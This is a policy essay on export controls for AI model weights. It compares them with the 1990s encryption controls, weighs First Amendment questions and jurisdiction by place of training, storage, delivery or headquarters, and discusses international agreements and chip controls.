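Distillation is most useful to developers that are short of computing power. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, describes a large and growing shortage in China and treats distillation as a response to it. Controls on chips may therefore make distillation more attractive. War on the Rocks concludes that stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress but not end it. That conclusion fits the evidence better than the official's account.

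### The encryption controls of the 1990s

US controls on encryption are the closest precedent for a control on weights. Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996 the State Department treated most of it as a munition, because strong encryption abroad would make it harder for American intelligence agencies to read foreign messages.

The US government generally let companies export mass-market encryption software only if its keys were short, so Netscape offered a 128-bit version of its web browser to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else. A 40-bit key has 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher found one such key in eight days using computers at several institutions. A 128-bit key has 2^88 times as many possible values.

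Strong encryption spread abroad despite US export controls. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon appeared on foreign computers. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in 1996. Printed books were exempt, so PGP's supporters also published its source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. Foreign companies also wrote their own encryption software. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

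President Clinton moved control over commercial encryption exports to the Commerce Department in 1996, but the usual exclusion for published software did not apply to encryption software. *Overview of ITAR Regulations Handout from February 2001 Session* (COGR, 2001), a guide for research universities, reproduces this exception. The Bureau of Export Administration (2001), as BIS was then called, also withheld from encryption software the exclusion for material taught in university courses.

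In January 2000 the government largely relaxed its licence requirements for encryption. Companies could export most retail encryption with keys of any length after a single technical review, except to a few countries under embargo. Anyone could post publicly available source code online if they notified the government. American companies had complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, online shops and banks needed secure connections, and the controls were faring badly in court. The government kept its jurisdiction, however, which is why the text of 2001 still makes an exception for encryption software.

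Weights, like encryption software, are easy to copy and have many legitimate uses, but they cost far more to produce. Zimmermann wrote the first version of PGP largely by himself, using published mathematics. IAPS cites Epoch AI data suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic have together spent over $18 billion since 2024 on computing for research and development. A foreign programmer could match an American encryption product in months, but only a few companies can match an advanced model, and they need chips that the United States controls.

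No one can rebuild a model from a published description, because the description does not contain the weights. Printing the weights is not a practical way around a control either, because a trillion weights at 16 bits each would fill more than a billion pages.

A control on weights also costs exporters less business than the controls on encryption did. An encryption program has to run on the user's own computer, since a customer who sent unprotected messages to an American server would have to trust the server's owner. Restricting the program therefore meant losing the customer. An AI company can keep its weights at home and still sell hosted access to most of the world. The encryption controls also left ordinary users with weak encryption that exposed them to criminals, whereas keeping a closed model's weights at home usually makes the weights safer from theft.

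These differences suggest that a control on closed weights could last longer than the encryption controls did. They matter less once a comparable open model is available, because someone else has already paid for the training and the model's files spread as easily as PGP did.

### Are weights speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech, and courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission to publish. Two encryption cases tested whether this protection covers computer code.

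As a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. As Lawfare recounts, the State Department refused him permission to share the source code or a paper describing the method. Bernstein sued, and a district court held that both were speech and that the licence requirement was unconstitutional. A panel of the federal appeals court for the western states agreed, two to one, in 1999. It objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadline and no real supervision by the courts. But the panel ruled only on source code and left open the status of object code, the form that computers run. The full court then withdrew the decision so it could rehear the case. The government changed its rules before the rehearing, so the ruling never became binding precedent.

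Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department let him export a printed chapter containing such code but required a licence for the electronic version. In April 2000 another federal appeals court held that source code is protected speech, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that the government may regulate what code does as well as what it expresses. The court said a restriction must further a substantial government interest and limit speech no more than necessary. It sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules met that standard.

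Neither case settles the status of weights. Weights are more like object code than source code, since no person writes them and hardly anyone can read meaning in them directly. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that weights generally express nothing, so a law limiting their transmission would regulate what they do. Another Lawfare article argues the opposite, that language models are models of expressive activity and have a clear claim to count as "pure speech", which would make restrictions much harder to defend.

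The first position seems stronger for a company that sends weights to a customer's server, because the company is delivering a working product rather than communicating ideas. It is weaker for publication, because researchers study published weights to learn how models work, and AISI notes that some safety research depends on access to them. Such research resembles the exchange of ideas that the court protected in Junger's case.

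Even if weights get only the limited protection that source code received in Junger, the gap between open and closed models would affect the result. The government could argue that it needs to stop an American laboratory from publishing a model far more dangerous than any open one. Its case would be much weaker if an equally capable Chinese model were already free to download, because the restriction would limit speech and achieve little.

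In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) accepts that the question is unsettled but argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections. The Supreme Court described the basic protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. The censor had to decide quickly, could block a film only briefly before a court reviewed the decision, and had to prove in court that the film was unprotected.

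A licence for publishing weights could work similarly. A developer would submit a model for testing, and BIS would have, say, 30 days to approve it or go to court. The judge might have to hear evidence about cyberweapons in secret, but courts already handle classified evidence. A short, fixed delay would be a small burden for most developers, while a mistaken approval would be impossible to reverse.

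The "is informed" letter of June 2026 met none of these standards. It took effect at once, had no end date and would be reviewed by a judge only if Anthropic challenged it. The 2018 export control law makes such challenges harder because it exempts export control decisions from the statute that people normally use to sue federal agencies. If BIS used a similar letter to stop a laboratory from publishing weights, the laboratory could raise much the same objections that succeeded before the panel in Bernstein's case.

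## Should jurisdiction depend on where a model was trained, stored or delivered?

Training, storage and delivery locations are useful grounds for jurisdiction at different times. The country where a model is trained can act before the model exists. The country where a copy is stored can protect that copy, and the country where the model is delivered can set conditions for its own market. The developer's headquarters can support a claim at every stage, but that claim loses most of its usefulness once someone else has the weights.

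### One model in four countries

Suppose a developer has its headquarters in country A. From January to April, it trains a closed model on rented chips in B. In May, it copies the weights to a data centre in C and deletes the copy in B. In June, it starts serving users in D from the data centre in C.

| Connecting factor | Which country could act? | When? | What could it do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of training | B | From the rental until the weights leave in May | Refuse or stop the training, or attach conditions to it |
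| Place of storage | B until May, then C | While a copy is in the country | Require guards, forbid further copying or seize the servers |
| Place of delivery | D | From June, though D can announce its conditions earlier | Forbid the service or require tests |
| Developer's headquarters | A | Throughout | Forbid the company to train, copy or sell the model anywhere |

B appears twice because the computers that train a model also hold its first copy. A country that controls only the movement of stored weights can therefore still block the export of a model trained there. China's draft of October 2026 would do this for models trained in China.

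B's law could also treat the model as a product of B, as US law treats items of US origin. B's claim would then continue after May and cover every later copy, so the data centre in C might need B's permission in 2030 to pass the weights to a company in E. B would have trouble enforcing this because it would have no servers to seize and perhaps nobody to fine. A fifth country could also claim the model, under a rule like the US foreign direct product rule, if that country's technology went into the chips.

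Suppose the developer discovers in July that its model can break into the software that runs power grids. A orders the company to delete the weights everywhere. C orders the data centre to keep them so that its own security service can study them. Both orders have a sound legal basis, but A's officials normally can't enforce theirs inside C without C's consent. A can fine the company or prosecute its managers, but C can send police to the data centre, so C would probably get its way in the short run. D can block the service, but that wouldn't affect the weights.

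### Five tests for a connecting factor

None of the four connecting factors is ideal. An ideal factor would be easy to observe and hard to change. It would let a government act before the model exists and reach every copy, and it would give only a few countries a claim to jurisdiction.

| Test | Training | Storage | Delivery | Headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a government observe it? | Large sites, yes; what runs on them, no | Rarely without the operator's help | Yes for a public service, less so for each user | Usually, unless the owners hide |
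| How cheaply can the developer change it? | At high cost if chips are scarce | Very cheaply | Only by giving up customers | At high cost for a large company |
| Does it allow action before the model exists? | Yes | No | Only through conditions announced in advance | Yes |
| Does it reach copies? | All of them in law, if training determines origin | Only those in the country | No, but it reaches any service that uses one | Those the company controls |
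| How many countries can claim it? | Usually one | Every country with a copy | Every country with users | Usually one or two |

*Training* is easy to observe only when the job is large. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty to halt work on AI far more capable than people. They expect data centres with the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips to be easy to find, and those with 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about 1,000, and think fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. Even at a large site, an outside observer can't easily tell whether the chips are training a model or answering users.

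A developer that wants to train in another country needs either to find one with enough chips to rent or to build a data centre, which takes much longer than moving a file. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites Epoch AI data showing that the fastest planned gigawatt site is expected to take 12 months to build, and that the fastest completed build of a leading data centre took around four months.

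Nobody can change where a model was trained after the fact, but a developer can lie about it, because the weights need not contain any record of the location. A developer can also make the location unclear by doing most of the training in country B and the last week in country E, so that the final weights first exist in E. Lawmakers then have to decide how much of the training must happen in a country for it to count. If they require at least 25% of the operations, no more than four countries can qualify, but a developer could split the work among five or more countries so that none does.

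A permanent claim of jurisdiction over a model has another drawback if the law exempts open weights. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that the 2025 US rule gave countries outside the favoured group a reason to turn to open-source AI, since publishing a model trained on US-controlled chips freed it from the control. The claim could therefore lead to the spread it was meant to prevent.

*Storage* does worst on most of the tests, since a developer can move a file in minutes without outsiders noticing. It is still useful for security, because only the country where a copy is stored can readily send inspectors to see who has access to the servers. That is a good reason to let C set security rules for the copy in C, but not to let C decide what happens to the model everywhere else.

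A developer can't easily escape jurisdiction based on *delivery* by moving itself or its computers, because its customers stay where they are. But the developer may find gaps in how a law defines the market it covers. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* cites researchers who expect companies to exploit the geographical limits of the EU's AI Act to keep serving European customers without meeting its requirements. If D's market is small, the developer may leave rather than meet D's conditions. Jurisdiction based on delivery also doesn't protect D from a foreign attacker who runs the same model privately.

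The location of the developer's *headquarters* is the best test overall while the developer still controls the weights. Moving a large company means moving staff, contracts and investors, and if the test is based on the ultimate parent, a developer can't avoid it by creating a new subsidiary. But a start-up can easily choose its country, so country A could lose future developers if its rules are much stricter than other countries'. The test also works badly for a joint venture with equal partners in two countries, or a group of volunteers with no headquarters.

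The strongest objection to basing jurisdiction on headquarters is political, because such a rule would leave most decisions to the United States and China. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that a few companies in these two countries produce the most capable models, and that the two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind them. After the June 2026 directive, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Countries in D's position would want some say over a model they depend on, even if giving them jurisdiction is a poor way to control the weights.

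A reasonable division would give A the main responsibility for what the developer does with its weights, B a say before training begins, C authority over security at its data centres and D authority over its own market. Conflicts would remain, but each country would be regulating something it can influence. If the weights leak, A's order to the developer no longer helps much, but C and D can still act against anyone who stores or sells a copy on their territory.

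### Several copies, split weights and temporary copies

Suppose the developer keeps identical copies in C, E and F. Each country can regulate the copy on its territory, but an order to delete one copy leaves the others intact. If the law let the developer name a main copy and gave the country holding it jurisdiction over the others, the developer could choose the country with the weakest rules, because the copies are interchangeable. It would be better to limit each storage country's jurisdiction to the copies on its territory, and to require the developer to keep a register of all copies and let A inspect the register.

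A developer can also split one copy between countries. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and the developer could keep the first half in C and the second half in E. A thief who takes one half cannot run the model. But if neither half needs a licence, the developer can export the whole model in two shipments. The law should therefore add up the pieces that one person or company can obtain. Uneven splits need particular care, because someone with 95% of the weights might be able to train a replacement for the rest at a small fraction of the original cost.

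A developer can also split the weights into two files that contain no usable information on their own but together reproduce the weights exactly. The developer generates a random file as long as the weights, combines the two bit by bit, and stores the random file in C and the combined file in E. It then makes little sense to ask which country stores the model, and it is more useful to ask who can put the files together and from where.

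US rules on encrypted storage take a similar approach, since a properly encrypted backup abroad generally isn't an export if the sender keeps the keys. Under such a test, the weights are effectively wherever someone can read them. Because the developer usually controls the keys, a test based on storage would then give results closer to one based on headquarters.

Temporary copies are more common than either kind of split. A popular service may hold hundreds of copies in its chips' memory and add more when demand rises. At busy times, the operator in C might borrow chips in E for an hour and then erase the copies on them.

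An exemption for short-lived copies would be simple, but a copy that exists for only an hour can still be stolen, because copying the file takes minutes. Requiring a licence for every copy would be unworkable because the number of copies changes constantly. It is more practical to approve sites and operators, then let those operators create and delete copies at the approved sites. If E is not on the approved list, the operator may not borrow chips there, even for an hour.

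Cloud companies' regional settings could help enforce this, and *Beyond Training* notes that they can also keep the logs in the same jurisdiction. Anthropic's own setting offers only the United States or the whole world, but cloud platforms that carry its models offer narrower regions. A regulator would still have to check that the operator follows the setting, since the customer sees only the model's answers.

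*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests the stricter approach of keeping the weights only in the data centre where they were trained and perhaps a few others. Monitoring how people use a model means monitoring every place where it runs, and having fewer places makes that possible. The drawbacks are slower answers for distant users and less protection against a local power failure. Countries without a copy would also depend more on those that have one.

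### If some countries limit frontier AI and others don't

A group of countries might agree to limit frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The group's options for dealing with the developer in the example would depend on which countries join.

| Members | What the group could do | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Stop the training or set conditions for it | Stop the developer's rivals from training in other countries |
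| C only | Secure the copy in C and forbid further copying | Prevent the training or control copies elsewhere |
| D only | Keep the service out of D | Control the weights |
| None of the four, but the group makes the chips | Refuse to supply B, or attach conditions to the sale | Easily stop B from using chips it already has |

A shared control on weights would bar a laboratory in a member country from selling its model to a company outside the group, installing it there or moving it to its own servers there. If members also agreed on security standards, the weights would be harder to steal. The control would matter most for existing models, which restrictions on future training don't affect.

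A control on model files would not stop outsiders from training their own models or keep a researcher from moving abroad with knowledge of how to build one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) considers the movement of researchers a serious problem because few people can advance the most capable models. Its proposed treaty would forbid member countries' citizens and companies from funding, teaching or otherwise helping banned research anywhere. This rule bases jurisdiction on nationality, so it can apply where a control on files cannot.

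The value of a control on weights also changes if the members stop developing better models, because outsiders can then match their best model and surpass it instead of still facing a newer one. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up only about six months into a US pause. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they expect the next country to catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

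Progress in training methods makes this harder. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Suppose an outside country has the equivalent of 1,000 H100 chips and runs them at 40% of their theoretical speed, or about 4 × 10^17 operations per second. Training a model that needs 10^26 operations would take eight years on these chips. After four years of progress at the estimated rate, an equally capable model would need 10^26 / 3^4, or about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, and the same chips could train it in 36 days.

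The rate is uncertain. A December 2025 MIRI analysis suggests that the figure for catching up might be 60 a year, in which case one year of progress would cut the same job to about seven weeks. Both calculations assume that research continues somewhere and that its results reach the outsiders. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains that the proposed treaty therefore restricts research as well as chips, because better data and algorithms would otherwise keep improving models. Companies could still serve their existing models.

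The draft treaty is based on the assumption that nobody can stop people from using open models that already exist. It would instead ban using more than 10^23 operations to train existing models further, and inspectors would enforce this limit by monitoring chips.

### Making access depend on membership

A group of countries can put pressure on outsiders without claiming jurisdiction over them. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries, much as existing bodies audit how countries oversee airlines and shipping. To qualify, a country would have to license developers, large data centres and models above a suggested compute threshold of 10^24 operations. Its regulators would also set security rules against unauthorised copying of weights.

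Certified countries would then refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export chips and models to them. In the four-country example, D could turn away the service because B or C lacked certification, even if A had it. D would be setting a condition for entry to its own market, not claiming the right to regulate training in B. The developer could meet that condition by training elsewhere. This would give the country of delivery influence over training and storage that it otherwise lacks.

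Trager and colleagues would go further and make enforcing the trade restrictions a condition of certification. Countries often leave it to others to punish rule-breakers because punishment is costly. Under this proposal, a country that stopped enforcing the restrictions would risk losing its own certificate. Trager and colleagues accept that such a strict agreement would be harder to start and might collapse if a large market left.

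The proposal would be hard to enforce for open models. Customs officers can turn away an aircraft from an uncertified country, but D can't easily stop someone from downloading a file, and an open model may have no seller to penalise. Even for closed models, D would have to trust records of where the model was trained. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical products.

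The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues similarly distinguishes between members and outsiders. Members would normally approve sales of AI chips to one another and refuse sales to everyone else. Outsiders could still rent chips in member countries under supervision, although members could later ban this or cut off outsiders' API access to models. Letting outsiders keep some access to hosted models would give them less reason to build their own, but more opportunity to train imitations on the hosted models' answers.

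MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that members would have to "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" to enforce the ban on outsiders, but would not have to enforce it themselves. In the full proposal, those measures range from sanctions to cyberattacks and, in extreme cases, the destruction of hardware. Members could argue that dangerous training abroad has substantial effects on them. That might justify a law about the training, but they would need a separate justification for using force against another country's data centre.

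Existing export control groups are much looser. Besides the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main ones cover missiles, nuclear technology, and chemical and biological materials. Members agree on common lists by consensus, then each decides on licences under its own law. No international court can punish a member that approves a bad sale. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms control, notes that governments can also control unlisted items. A group would therefore not have to wait for a perfect definition of a dangerous model.

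Some of the groups also have a "no undercut" policy. If one member refuses a sale, the others should not make it, at least without consulting first. This would be useful for weights, because a buyer that one laboratory turns away could otherwise ask a laboratory in another member country. But two companies' models, unlike two batches of the same chemical, are never identical, so members would have to agree on when one model is a substitute for another. They could perhaps compare the models' scores on tests of dangerous abilities.

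CoCom, the Western group that restricted exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War, was stricter, and a member could block another's request for an exception. That was possible partly because its members shared an adversary. A group that included both the United States and China would have no shared adversary, and a veto could leave it unable to act. Under the draft treaty, the Chinese and American governments would each have a veto over the central decisions, including any change to the treaty's limits that lasts more than 30 days.

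A powerful supplier can also enforce its rules without a treaty. The 2025 US rule divided countries into three groups with different access to chips and weights. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described this as encouraging AI development in friendly nations and the adoption of US standards. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security threatened countries that tolerate evasion with penalties that include a lower status in the US export control system. Such pressure is quicker than negotiating a treaty, but it gives other countries no vote on the rules.

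Exclusion can also encourage outsiders to develop the technology themselves. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States could deny others its GPS signal in a crisis, and that possibility alone led China to build BeiDou and even Europe, an ally, to build Galileo. A group that withholds weights should expect some outsiders to train their own models. The group is in a much better position if those outsiders can't get the chips they need.

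Members may also want to leave. Finke recommends letting them withdraw with four months' notice, so that they can respond in time if an outside country suddenly obtains enough chips to match them. Under MIRI's stricter draft, a departing country would spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters. Inspectors could confirm that the chips no longer work, but they could not confirm in the same way that the country had deleted every copy of a model it received as a member. A group should therefore be careful about sharing weights even among its members.

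### Chips first, weights first or both

The best case for controlling chips first is that it can prevent a dangerous model from existing. Scher and colleagues argue that governments need to act before training, because once a model can cause a catastrophe merely by running, they also have to control its use. The supply of chips is also unusually concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Chips wear out and become obsolete, so a country that cannot buy more gradually falls behind. A shortage also limits what it can do with stolen weights.

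Chip controls take time to work, though, and the case for controlling weights first rests on this delay. A country may already have enough chips to run an advanced model, so stopping new sales wouldn't prevent it from running a stolen one. A leak is also permanent, whereas a government can partly correct a mistake with chips by cutting off the next shipment. Governments would also have to deal with only a few developers. Another reason to start early is that securing weights against the most capable states could take many years, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

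The case for *both* is the one that the Bureau of Industry and Security made in 2025: a hostile government can train a model or steal one. Some invented numbers show how the controls interact. Suppose an outsider has a 60% chance of training a dangerous model within three years and, independently, a 30% chance of stealing one. Chip controls cut the first chance to 20%, and weight controls cut the second to 10%. The outsider's chance of getting a model by at least one route is 1 − (1 − chance of training) × (1 − chance of theft):

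| | No control on weights | Control on weights |
|---|---|---|
| No control on chips | 72% | 64% |
| Control on chips | 44% | 28% |

In this example, controlling weights reduces the danger by 8 percentage points without chip controls and by 16 points with them, because protecting the weights matters more when the outsider has no easy alternative. Chip controls alone reduce the danger more than weight controls alone, but only because the outsider in the example is more likely to train a model than to steal one. If the outsider had few chips and excellent spies, weight controls would reduce the danger more. The example also omits a third route, downloading a comparable published model.

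Controls on chips and controls on model weights need different member countries. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which makes much of the specialised memory, could restrict chips together even if China stayed outside the group and kept developing its own. Controlling the most advanced weights depends more on China, because Chinese companies train some of the best models and publish many of them. Without China, the group could still protect closed American weights from theft, but it could not keep comparable Chinese models from reaching everyone else.
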